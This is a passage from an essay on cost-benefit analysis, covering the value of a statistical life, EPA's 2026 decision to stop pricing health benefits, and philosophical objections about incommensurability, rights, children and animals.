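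Still, leaving out non-use value would have made the spill look much less harmful. NC State University reports an estimate of $661 million for lost recreation, less than a twentieth of the survey's total. In the 2016 settlement, BP agreed to pay $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, about half the survey's total. The details of the negotiations are confidential, so the settlement does not show how much weight either side gave the survey.

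## What does the price of a small risk say about the worth of a life?

Drivers pay extra for safer cars, and employers usually have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. Markets therefore provide evidence of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, unlike what they will pay to keep a distant beach clean. Governments rely heavily on this evidence. According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, most of the benefits of American federal regulations in recent decades have come from reducing deaths caused by fine particles and ozone. To compare those deaths with the cost of preventing them, agencies use what people would pay for small changes in risk.

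### From a small risk to a large sum

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from something in their water, and each would pay $50 to remove it. Removing it would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $5 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the payment for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of the cut:

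VSL = $50 ÷ (1/100,000) = $5 million

The $5 million figure is a rate, like a speed, so it does not mean that any of these people would die for $5 million or could pay that much to stay alive. A driver who does 60 miles an hour for one minute covers only a mile, and may not have enough petrol to drive sixty miles.

The rate at which a person trades money for risk can change a great deal as the risk grows. A man with $100,000 might have a utility of 51 − 100,000/m if he is alive with m dollars and zero if he is dead. His utility now is 50, so he will accept a risk of death only if the payment keeps his expected utility at least 50.

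| Risk of death | Least he would accept | Payment divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $5.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,270 | $5.3 million |
| 1 in 100 | $102,000 | $10.2 million |
| 1 in 50 or more | No amount is enough | No finite figure |

A person can consistently accept $50 for a very small risk of death and refuse a billion dollars for a large one, because money is no use to them if they die, and each extra dollar does less for them if they live.

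More generally, let p be a person's risk of death, w her wealth, u(w) her utility if she lives, and v(w) her utility if she dies, which might include the good of leaving money to her children. Her value of a statistical life is then:

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) ÷ ((1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w))

The numerator is how much better it is for a woman to live than to die, and the denominator is her expected marginal utility of money. Her figure can therefore be low either because she has little to live for or because she is poor and needs her money for other things, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

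### Evidence from wages and surveys

Agencies rely mainly on wages. Sunstein explains that if workers want $900 more a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $9 million. Real jobs also differ in hours, skill and unpleasantness, so researchers have to estimate how much of the difference in pay is due to the risk. Sunstein lists nine early studies that agencies long relied on, and their estimates range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. Later work has refined the methods, but workers may still not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no better job to go to.

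Sunstein sees a large advantage in wage studies because they avoid the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. If workers who take a risk earn $600 more, workers who refuse it give up the same $600. But a wage is a price, and Dupuit showed that a price only puts a limit on what people would give or take. The workers who took the job might have done it for an extra $200. Those who refused wanted more than $600, perhaps much more, and a wage study doesn't show what they would demand if somebody imposed the risk on them.

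Researchers can use surveys to ask about the exact risk that a policy would reduce, such as cancer from arsenic in drinking water, and can include people who don't work. But the questions are hypothetical, and most people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death should pay nearly $100 to remove one twice as large. James Hammitt and John Graham found in 1999 that survey answers usually rise by much less than they should. If people offer $60 to remove the larger risk, the same survey method gives a value per life of $5 million for the smaller risk and $3 million for the larger.

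A 2025 OECD review of this evidence, described by Resources for the Future, covered 277 studies from 49 countries. The US Department of Transportation adopted a figure of $9.1 million in 2013 and had raised it to $13.2 million by 2023 to keep up with prices and incomes. EPA has long used a default of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.2 million in 2023 prices before adjusting for income growth. Both agencies apply a single figure to everyone.

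### Schelling's case for valuing risks

Analysts once valued lives by the earnings lost when someone died. By that method, preventing a retired woman's death has no value, or negative value if the analyst subtracts what she would have consumed. The economist Thomas Schelling objected in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that lost earnings measure people's livelihoods, although what people mostly want is to stay alive.

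Schelling also distinguished the life of a known person from a statistical life. Strangers will send money if a newspaper reports that a small girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone will be moved by a report that hospitals will deteriorate without a new sales tax and that slightly more patients will die. He thought officials could decide about the hospitals without putting a price on the girl. The tax would buy a small reduction in risk for many people. Since they would both benefit from the reduction and pay for it, it made sense to ask what it was worth to them.

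The most persuasive argument for willingness to pay is that people trade small risks of death for money all the time. A man who drives to a cheaper supermarket accepts a slightly higher risk of dying to save a few dollars, and nobody thinks he is selling his life. The argument is harder to accept when some people bear the risk and others save the money.

### Broome's objection

The philosopher and economist John Broome replied in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978) that the method works only because nobody knows who will die. Suppose a new bridge would be worth $8 million to a town of 100,000 people, and building it will kill exactly one of them. Each resident would accept $50 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so compensating them all would take $5 million, less than the bridge is worth, and the bridge passes the test. Now suppose a sealed envelope contains the name of the person who will die.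 If an official opens it, the bridge will fail the test, because the person named would not accept any amount of money to be killed.

The official knows this without opening the envelope, because the bridge would fail the cost-benefit test whatever name she read. The bridge and the death are the same in both cases, and only her knowledge changes. Broome concluded that a life cannot be worth $5 million while the envelope is shut and more than any sum once it is open.

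Several economists replied in the same journal the following year, including Michael Jones-Lee, and James Buchanan and Roger Faith. They defended valuing risks as they stand when the decision is made. The envelope is imaginary, and a real town has to choose without it. If each resident really receives $50, everyone prefers the bridge beforehand, including the person who will be unlucky. It would be odd for an official to refuse them something they all want because one of them will later regret it.

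Another reply is that a compensation test gives no answer when there are infinite losses on both sides. Ambulances will use the bridge, so it will also save people who would have died without it, and they too would have refused any sum for their lives. Broome could accept this, since he objected to using compensation to decide about deaths and was not arguing that towns should never build bridges.

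Learning who would die has a stranger effect on willingness to pay. If the residents don't know, they would together pay $5 million to prevent the death. Once they know, the victim can offer at most everything she owns, say $100,000, and the others are no longer at risk. Unless the others give out of kindness, the amount people would pay to save her falls by 98%, though surely her life is no less valuable than before.

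The replies give a good reason to use the figure as a guide to what people would choose when a policy spreads small risks over many of them. But Broome's objection still holds against anyone who calls the figure the worth of a life, and the objection is stronger when an official could find out who is in danger. If a cheap blood test would identify the one person whom a chemical will kill, declining to run the test should not make the chemical acceptable.

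### Older people

In 2003 American newspapers reported that the EPA had considered valuing older people's lives at a discount. The agency had analysed Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to control pollution from power plants, and one of its alternative estimates used $3.7 million for each death of a person under 70 and $2.3 million for each death of an older person. The difference came from a British survey. Campaigners called it the "senior death discount", and in May the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, promised not to use the discount in decisions.

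The usual argument for a discount is that an older person has fewer years to lose, which reduces the numerator of the formula. But age can also reduce the denominator, because a woman of 80 may have savings that she has little time left to spend and would gladly give up for a safer year. The amount older people would pay therefore need not fall in proportion to their remaining years. Someone who thinks years are what matters should count them directly, as some health measures do without using prices.

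In a passage Sunstein quotes, EPA's scientific advisers blamed the protests on "a failure of communication", saying that the public confuses the intrinsic value of human beings with the different amounts that people in different circumstances would pay. The distinction is sound, but explaining it would not answer every complaint. If an agency uses the lower figure to decide whose air to clean first, and everybody pays for the cleaning, older people get less protection whatever the figure measures.

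### Poorer countries

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo arguing that polluting industries should move to poor countries, partly because illness and death cost least where wages are lowest. It called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages "impeccable". After the memo leaked, Summers said it was meant ironically. The memo measured harm by lost earnings, a measure Schelling had rejected, but willingness to pay leads to a similar ranking because poor people can't offer much for safety.

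That became an official dispute four years later. For the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a group of economists estimated the damage from global warming, valuing a death at about $1.5 million in a rich country and $150,000 in a poor one. Delegates from developing countries objected strongly, and the governments' summary of the report did not endorse the figures.

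The economists could say that the figures described what people would pay, and for some decisions they are the right ones. If a poor country used the rich country's figure to set its own safety rules, it might make its citizens buy expensive filters with money they need for food. Climate change is different because much of the pollution comes from other countries. Suppose a rich country can save $1 million by emitting gases that will kill two people. Under these figures, it should cut its emissions if the victims live in another rich country, where the harm is valued at $3 million, but not if they live in a poor country, where the harm is valued at only $300,000. The emissions are then justified only because the victims are poor, and nobody is offering them the $300,000.

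Distributional weights would largely remove the difference between the values assigned to a death in the rich country and one in the poor country. If people in the rich country have ten times as much money, and a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poor, the weighted values of the two deaths are equal. The lower figure would also rise if we asked what compensation the victims would accept, on the ground that they had a right not to be harmed, although poor people may accept less than rich people would.

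### Letting the figure vary

Sunstein argues that the figure should vary much more than it does, at least when people pay the whole cost of their own protection. Suppose people would pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in a car crash and $100 to avoid an equal risk of dying of cancer. An agency that uses $75 for both will require a $60 car safety device that buyers value at $50, and reject a $90 water treatment that they value at $100.

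Sunstein applies the same reasoning to people. A lower figure for poor people would protect them from forced purchases, and he sees this as a form of equality because nobody, rich or poor, would have to pay more for safety than they are willing to. If the government wants poor people to be safer, it should subsidise the protection. This matches Bar-Gill's result that individual figures are a good guide when the beneficiaries pay but a bad one when others do.

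A rule that fails the cost-benefit test may still do more good than harm if people other than its beneficiaries pay for it. But Sunstein thinks regulators should follow the test unless they have compelling evidence against it, because welfare is so hard to measure directly.

His argument is convincing for a safety device that each person can choose to buy or not, but it is much harder to apply to air. Neighbours with very different incomes breathe the same air, and they bear the cost of cleaning it through electricity bills, wages and dividends, in proportions that nobody knows exactly. A single figure for everyone will be wrong for most of them, but using one at least avoids giving the cleanest air to the people who can pay most for it.

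### EPA stops pricing the benefits of cleaner air

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the main health benefits of its air pollution rules. EPA (2026) announced this in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas-fired turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides. These gases help to form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), both of which can shorten lives. The agency will still count the tons of pollution, but it said it would not value the effects of PM2.5 and ozone in money until it was "confident enough in the modeling".

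EPA's main reason was that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, a shortcut designed for screening, although a ton released beside a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also said that pollution's effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and questioned whether to count benefits where the air already meets national standards. It noted that reductions in PM2.5 and ozone had accounted for most of the measured benefits, even for rules aimed at other pollutants.

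According to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the new wording would go into all the air office's proposals. LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that EPA's press secretary responded to such headlines by saying the agency still considers health and has only stopped giving it a dollar value.

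Resources for the Future, whose economists have worked on these methods for decades, rejected each of the agency's reasons. It pointed out that EPA had for years published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its best estimates, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its approach. National standards are a policy decision, and most of the experts EPA consulted found no level below which fine particles are harmless. The agency also still reported costs in dollars, although they are uncertain too.

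EPA is right that a national average per ton can be badly wrong for a particular place, but that is a reason to model the place or publish a wide range. Most of its complaints are about how many people pollution kills. Only one item on its list of uncertainties, "mortality valuation", is about what preventing a death is worth. The agency could have left out the dollar value and still estimated the number of deaths, but it gave neither and described the illnesses in words.

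The turbine rule itself was small. EPA expects it to save companies between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The agency had proposed a stricter version in 2024, and E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that it estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million at the time. The final analysis includes the companies' savings but no figure for the health benefits that might have been gained instead.

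Larger rules followed. On 24 February EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the two analyses, both of which cover 2028 to 2037:

| | Adopting the limits (2024) | Repealing them (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' costs | $790 million cost | $670 million saving |
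| Health effects of PM2.5 and ozone | $260 million benefit | No figure |
| Effects of carbon dioxide | $130 million benefit | No figure |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | Amounts only, no price | Amounts only, no price |

In September the EPA repealed most of its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and environmental and health groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimated that this repeal, the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for cars and a further planned change to car standards would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal alone, it estimated that the lost health benefits would be more than double the savings the EPA estimated.

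The courts may have to decide whether the agency can do this. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider costs and benefits but has no enforceable duty to do so in any particular way. Hart-Curran notes that an agency may change its policy but must explain why it is disregarding the facts behind the old one. Hart-Curran expects challengers to argue that EPA has not explained enough.

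### A benefit with no price

A benefit can count even if it has no price. The 2024 mercury limits had priced benefits of $390 million and costs of $790 million, so they would have failed a test that ignored everything without a price. EPA adopted them anyway, under a law that required it to take account of better technology, and described the benefits of less mercury in words. Readers could still use the prices to see the $400 million gap and consider whether the cuts in toxic metals were plausibly worth at least that much over the decade. The 2026 figures give them no such gap to judge, only a saving of $670 million beside a list of illnesses. The legal scholar Richard Revesz told NPR that harms without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one.

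Officials also can't avoid the trade-off by declining to state it. According to Great Lakes Now, when EPA adopted greenhouse gas limits for power plants in 2024, it expected them to cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits, including about 1,200 premature deaths avoided. If those deaths are an annual figure, the limits cost roughly $820,000 for each death avoided. An official who accepted the estimates of cost and deaths but repealed the limits to save the money would be valuing the prevention of a death at less than that, a small fraction of the figure any American agency uses.

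The official could instead reject the estimate of 1,200 deaths, as EPA's remarks about uncertainty suggest. But at about $11 million per death, preventing only about 90 deaths a year would justify the cost of the limits. The true number would have to be more than 90% below the estimate for the prevented deaths alone not to justify the cost, and EPA's general remarks about false precision do not show an error of that size.

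## What kinds of value, and whose interests, does it leave out?

Suppose everyone in a town is equally wealthy, knows the relevant facts and has stable preferences. A developer wants to build flats on an old cemetery. The flats would be worth $500,000 more to their buyers than they would cost to build, and the residents would together pay $400,000 to leave the graves alone. The flats pass the cost-benefit test, and poverty, ignorance and shifting preferences have not distorted the result. Some residents would still object that the test ignores what matters. They might say that the town owes the dead respect, or that building there is wrong whatever anyone would pay. Others might refuse to name a sum, or feel that putting a price on the cemetery would degrade it. Philosophers have developed each of these reactions into an argument.

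### Respect, love and use

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1993), in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, argues that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. We use a hammer, respect a colleague, admire a painting and love a child, and each attitude calls for different conduct. The owner of a hammer can swap it for a better one, but a mother who loves her child would not look for a better child. Markets suit things that people properly value for their use, because a buyer can do what she wants with her purchase without explaining herself to anyone. Anderson thinks economists who measure everything by payment treat all goods as things to be used.

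She applies this to the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life. A miner who takes a dangerous job may see himself as meeting a responsibility to feed his family, not as selling some of his safety. His extra pay would then be poor evidence of how he values his life.

Payment can express more than use. People buy flowers for funerals, and they pay vets thousands of dollars to treat old dogs that nobody would buy. They do so out of love or respect, and the amounts they spend are some indication of how much they care.

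A weaker version of Anderson's point survives this reply. An official can't learn from the amount what kind of treatment a good calls for. If a council destroys a warehouse worth $400,000, a cheque for that sum may be all it owes. If it digs up the cemetery and posts cheques to the families, it has behaved badly even if each family gets the amount it named, because it also owed them notice, a chance to object and a decent reburial. The council could do all that and still use the dollar figure when deciding whether to build, so the argument is a better reason for officials to consider more than the figure than to do without it.

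### Judgements and wants

The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about Walt Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff saw no inconsistency, because the students were speaking as consumers when they said what they would like for themselves and as citizens when they said what the country ought to do.

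Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, uses some of Sagoff's comparisons to explain his argument that adding up judgements as if they were wishes is a "category mistake". No court would reach a verdict by asking jurors, before they had heard any evidence, how strongly they would prefer a conviction. A verdict is right or wrong, and jurors can give reasons for it, whereas a wish is only strong or weak. Similarly, a school should not decide whether to teach creationism by finding out whether enough parents would pay for the lessons.

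In *The Assumptions of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Alan Holland (1995) imagines asking members of the Church of England how much they would pay to have women priests. He finds the question very odd, and thinks that questions about preserving nature are often odd for the same reason. He also uses it to reinterpret the surveys in which people would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Someone who would give a large sum to see one woman become a priest might give no more to see twenty, because the principle is the same. On this account, the survey respondents were neither confused nor buying moral satisfaction. The explanation works well for priests but less well for Holland's other example, saving people from hanging, where the number saved does seem to matter.

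In *Environmental Economics*, Sagoff argues that economists ask people what they would pay to protect whales, then treat the answers as what they would pay for a benefit to themselves. Economists who count moral commitments as personal benefits misdescribe them, in Sagoff's view, but those who leave them out ignore the reasons people give when they argue about policy.

In *Environmental Economics*, an article written in reply, the economist Raymond Kopp argues that people have preferences about how society behaves, just as they do about coffee and tea, and that they trade these preferences off against other things. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but gives less in hard times because he also has a duty to his children. Anyone who pays extra for free-range eggs or gives a tenth of her income to a church expresses a moral view with money. She has to decide how much to give,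 and it would be strange to call that decision a category mistake.

Kopp goes too far when he adds that people who act on their ethical preferences do so for their own benefit. He applies this even to Richard Dudgeon, a character in a Bernard Shaw play who is ready to hang in another man's place. Posner and Sunstein (2017) are more careful in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*. They want agencies to count the losses of people who care about a moral question, using willingness to pay to measure those losses. But they accept that preventing those losses is not the main reason to protect moral values. If a factory mistreats its workers, the distress of people who read about it is real, but it is not what makes the mistreatment wrong.

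Sagoff has more trouble explaining how much pollution to cut. A citizen's judgment that pollution is wrong doesn't settle whether to spend $1 billion or $50 billion on reducing it. He recommends cutting pollution until the cost of further cuts starts to climb steeply, which he calls the "knee" of the cost curve. A review of his later book, *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that economists should not turn principles into private benefits, but points out that some cost curves have no knee and others have several. It adds that stopping well before the knee or going well beyond it can be sensible, depending on what is at stake. Keat adds that people share values about consumption as well as about nature, so they have to decide as citizens how much of one to give up for the other. What they would be prepared to give up is relevant to that decision.

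Whether $400,000 matters in the town's case depends on why building on the graves is wrong. If it is wrong whatever the benefits, as convicting an innocent man is, the figure is irrelevant. If the harm is one of several good and bad effects to be weighed, the town needs some idea of how much it would give up to avoid that harm.

### Refusing to set a price

Goods are incommensurable if their values cannot be put on one common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a woman can't say that a career as a cellist would be better for her than one as a surgeon, or worse. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for surgeons would settle the matter. If it doesn't, they were never equal. Writing C for the cello, S for surgery and S+ for surgery with the higher salary:

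S+ is better than S, but S+ is neither better nor worse than C.

If there are gaps of this kind between a good and money, no sum leaves a person exactly indifferent, so her willingness to pay for the good is undefined.

Raz also thought that refusing to compare some things, such as friendship, with money is part of having them. A man who would drop his friend for $50,000 shows that he was not much of a friend, rather than how much the friendship was worth. Friends who would refuse the money need not put an infinite value on each other's company, because they may object to the exchange itself and not simply to the time apart. Raz observed that a woman who would be indignant at an offer of cash to spend a month away from her husband might still take a job that kept her away for a month.

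Unlike Sagoff's, this objection applies even when people think only about their own lives. A woman who says that no sum would make up for losing her view of a river may not be making a moral judgement. Holland suggests that such people are bothered by the implication that the thing is replaceable. One bag of sugar is as good as another, but people may love a place partly because there is no other like it. He considers asking people how many hours they would give up, since everybody has the same number of hours in a day. That would avoid the associations of money, but there would still have to be some number of hours that exactly balanced the loss.

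The usual reply is that budgets force people to make these comparisons anyway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in his dictionary entry *Cost-benefit analysis* that taking money out of the analysis would not remove the difficulty. A health service with a fixed budget would still have to decide how many prevented cases of childhood diabetes outweigh one death. He describes such "impossible" comparisons as "inherent in all major social decisions".

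He is right that officials have to choose, but a choice doesn't prove that there was a common scale. The woman may become a surgeon without ever having found surgery better. Amartya Sen's *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) shows how to choose systematically without a common scale. Sen retells the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not rank two haystacks. The ass was waiting to find the best option, when it needed only to avoid any option that was worse than another it could have had. Starving was such an option, because eating either haystack would have been better.

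Officials can do the same with a range of values. Suppose the residents agree that saving the graves is worth between $50,000 and $2 million, but can't be more exact. The town should move the flats to the next field if that would cost $30,000, but not if it would cost $5 million. At $500,000, neither choice is clearly worse, so the town can make either one. Incommensurability therefore leaves some questions without a single right answer, but the figures can still help with the others. Sen objects that analysts often insist on a complete ranking, and get it by inventing precise values or dropping whatever they can't measure exactly.

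### When payment changes the good

The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that selling some goods spoils them. If the Nobel committee sold one of its prizes, the buyer would get a medal without the honour. Other goods keep only some of their value when sold. A best man who bought his speech online might still make the guests laugh, but the groom would think less of the speech if he found out.

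The best-known evidence comes from a 20-week study of ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel, described in Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes picked up their children late, which kept the teachers waiting. After four weeks, six of the nurseries began charging 10 shekels, about $3, when a parent was more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups then almost doubled, and they stayed at the higher rate after the nurseries dropped the fine.

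Sandel argues that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a simpler explanation. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the small fine that it would be nothing serious. In that case, their sense of obligation need not have changed. Either explanation would explain why the lateness continued after the fine ended.

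In a 1993 survey in Switzerland, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site near their homes, and 51% said yes. When they added that parliament would pay each resident several thousand dollars a year, support fell to 25%. Someone who would accept the site for nothing has a willingness to accept of zero, and in standard theory should be happier still with a payment. The money seems to have made people see acceptance as a deal rather than a civic duty. It may also have made the site sound more dangerous, although few respondents said so.

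The evidence on blood donation is more mixed, and suggests that payment can drive out other motives but often doesn't. In 1970 the sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood discourages people from giving it. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested this in Sweden in 2008 by offering people about $7 to become donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but the offer had no significant effect on men, and the fall disappeared when people could give the money to charity. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed trials at real blood drives in 2013 and found that almost all the rewards offered increased donations.

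Defenders of willingness to pay can also reply that assigning a dollar value to something in order to make a decision differs from selling it. Hansson argues that the values in a cost-benefit analysis are not prices, because there is no market. An agency that values each death it prevents at $11 million has not given anyone the right to kill a person for that sum.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Market-Inalienability* (1987) that even talking about some things as if they were for sale does harm. In her example, a person who describes rape as the loss of something with a price has misunderstood what is wrong with it, even though nobody is proposing to sell anything. The example is persuasive, but it concerns how we understand a wrong, and it is less clear that a figure in the appendix of a transport study affects how anyone thinks. The Swiss survey gives Radin more support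 than the nursery and blood studies, because they involved real payments and its money was only hypothetical. It suggests that asking people what compensation they would take can itself change the answer.

### What Sen finds missing

Sen accepts weighing costs against benefits as a very general approach that people with quite different values could share, but he objects to the narrow version that economists usually practise. One of his examples is India's Narmada dam project, which would bring water to a great many people and flood the homes of many others. Its opponents also argued in terms of costs, but they meant "human costs" that the official analysis had ignored or undercounted.

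Part of what Sen finds missing is how an outcome comes about. Suppose a thousand families leave a valley, and each would have accepted the same sum to go. An analyst who looks only at the move and the money gets the same result whether the families left by agreement or the police dragged them out. Sen thinks that the violation of a right is itself a consequence, and that analysts could count it as one.

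The analysis can also leave out freedom. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but the first could have eaten. If she lost that option, she would eat no less, but she would no longer be fasting. An analyst who values only what people end up with would record no loss.

The project may also change people's values. Ten years after moving to a city, a farmer may care less about land and more about his children's schooling. Analysts then have to decide whether to judge the move by his old values or his new ones. Sen admits he has no good solution, but he thinks an unsolved problem should make people more modest about their recommendations.

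Willingness to pay also leaves out how one person's contribution to a public good depends on what others contribute. If a survey finds that Sen would pay $20 to undo the damage from the Exxon Valdez spill, the analyst treats this as the price he would pay to undo it single-handedly. Sen says that no practical person could take seriously a question about undoing it alone. If he answers a more realistic question, about what he would contribute to a joint effort, he might give more because others gave, or keep his money because they had already given enough. Toothpaste doesn't raise this problem, since what he pays for it doesn't depend on what his neighbours pay for theirs. Sen would rather describe complete alternatives to people, including who would do what, and ask which they prefer. A vote on a programme with a stated tax, like the one in the Alaskan survey, partly does this.

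Sen also criticises the neglect of distribution and calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing", since any compensation actually paid is already part of the outcome. He still finds willingness to pay useful for comparing things that an official could give to the same person. He also accepts that each omission makes the analysis easier. An agency that tried to include everything on his list would have to agree on how bad a forced eviction is, and it might never finish its analysis.

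### Rights and malicious wishes

Sen's proposal to count the violation of rights as a cost runs into difficulty when the benefits are large. Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, mentions a lethal game show that millions of people enjoy. He thinks cost-benefit analysis is unfit to judge the show because the method deals with small risks and the contestants face substantial harm. But the producers could turn the harm into a small risk, like the one in Broome's bridge example, by choosing their victim at random from a country of 10 million people. At $11 million for a statistical life, each resident's risk would cost $1.10, or $11 million in all. If 2 million viewers would pay $10 each, the show would pass a cost-benefit test by $9 million.

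In reality the residents would demand far more than $1.10 to take part in such a lottery, and the show would probably fail the test. But it would fail because people were outraged, so the same show would pass in a country where they weren't.

Adding a cost for the violation itself only raises the number of viewers needed to justify the killing. If the analyst counts the killing as a further loss of $100 million, the show is rejected with 2 million viewers but approved with 12 million. If the analyst makes the loss infinite, it rules out any policy with the slightest chance of violating a right, including having a police force, since the police sometimes arrest innocent people. It seems better to treat such rights as limits that remove some options before anyone adds up the gains and losses of the rest. These limits don't determine how much to spend on preventing murders or on lawyers for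 poor defendants, and willingness to pay may still help with those decisions.

Willingness to pay also counts malicious preferences. Suppose that thirty neighbours would each pay $1,000 to keep a family out of their street because of its religion, and that the family would pay $20,000 to live there. By this measure, keeping the family out is worth $10,000 more than letting it in. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. That gives the right answer here, but somebody has to decide which preferences are malicious, and the analyst can no longer claim only to record what people want.

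Ronald Dworkin distrusted all preferences about what other people should get, even kind ones, because counting them makes a person's share depend on how much others like him. His approach avoids judging anyone's motives, but an analyst who followed it strictly would also ignore what people would pay to help strangers. That would entirely leave out people who have no money, because their interests count only through what others would pay on their behalf. In the case of the family, a law against religious discrimination is simpler, because it removes the option to discriminate. Posner and Sunstein likewise accept that the law puts some moral commitments off limits.

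### Children

A one-year-old would pay nothing to avoid a risk of death because she has no money and doesn't know what a risk is. Sunstein (2024), in *Regulators Should Value Nonhuman Animals*, says that we learn "exactly nothing" from her zero about how much good it would do to protect her. When a buyer would pay at most $800 for a laptop, that limit does give some indication of how much good the laptop would do him.

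Parents' willingness to pay is the obvious substitute for a child's own. Some studies find that parents would pay about as much to reduce a risk to their child as to reduce the same risk to themselves, which would put the value of a child's statistical life at around $12 million. But that measures what the child's safety is worth to the parents. Sunstein thinks the child's own welfare has to be added, and that nobody has the data to say how much to add. He suggests that the number of years a child has left might justify a figure closer to $20 million than to $5 million.

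Davidson proposes valuing a harm to a child at the lowest cost of doing her an equal amount of good. He assumes that the child has a right not to be harmed, so the relevant amount is what she should accept as compensation, and the analyst works this out for her. If a factory slightly raises a girl's risk of injury, and a $40 stair gate would lower it by the same amount, the harm is valued at $40. The method doesn't depend on what her parents pay or on comparing her with anyone else.

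The method gives low figures for neglected children because their parents have not yet made even cheap improvements, such as buying a stair gate. In a careful home these are already in place, and the next improvement might cost $2,000. Davidson accepts this and says the injustice lies in the children's circumstances, not in the figures. That seems fair if someone then buys the gate. If nobody does, an official who uses the figures to choose a site for a factory will put it near the neglected children and make their circumstances worse.

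### Animals

*The economic standing of animals*, by Leitzel and Shaikh, describes animals as lacking "standing", a legal term for the right to have one's interests considered. An animal's welfare usually counts in a cost-benefit analysis only to the extent that humans care about it. Suppose a regulation would give a million hens more room, and each of 2 million households would pay $5 for it. The benefit is $10 million, or $10 a hen. If a television documentary about battery farms raised the average payment to $15, the benefit would be $30 a hen. If nobody cared, it would be zero. The hens would suffer the same amount in each case.

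Willingness to pay favours animals that people know and like. American officials scatter baits containing rabies vaccine for wild raccoons and foxes, and studies of the programme count the savings on human treatment, pets and livestock. The studies leave out the benefit to raccoons that escape a painful death, because nobody is paying for that benefit.

The payments also depend on what people know. Sentient Media reports that free-range eggs grew from 10% of British production in 1996 to about 75%, and quotes a researcher who thinks shoppers would pay a lot more for animal welfare if they could tell which products provided it. Payments may also reflect motives other than concern for animals. Vander Naald and Cameron, in *Willingness to pay for other species' well-being*, argue that after an environmental disaster, some of what people would pay to relieve injured wildlife comes from outrage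 at whoever caused it, and they would subtract that part.

Researchers have proposed several ways to put a figure on harm to animals:

| Proxy | Example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | $2,000 or more for a Labrador puppy | What buyers pay |
| Payments to protect a pet | About $6,700 for each dog's death prevented | What owners say they would pay |
| Cost of preventing an equal harm elsewhere | About $13,000 a bat, over $200,000 a tiger | What conservation costs |
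| Conversion from human health | Depends on the ratio between species | An analyst's estimate of the animal's capacity for welfare |

The figure for dogs comes from a survey by Deven Carlson and colleagues, who asked owners whether they would pay a stated amount to vaccinate their dog against a new strain of flu. Sunstein suggests that agencies could start with $10,000 as a lower limit, but he is uneasy about it. That amount implies that a dog's life is worth about a thousandth of a person's, and it measures what the dog is worth to its owner.

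Davidson uses the same method for animals as for children. If a wind farm will kill bats, the analyst finds out what it would cost to save the same number by protecting bat habitat elsewhere. An American estimate is between $6,000 and $20,000 a bat, so a wind farm that kills a hundred bats does about $1.3 million of harm. The analyst doesn't have to know what a bat feels or compare it with a person. But the figure still depends on human concern, because where people have done little to protect a species, cheap ways of helping it remain, and the figure is low.

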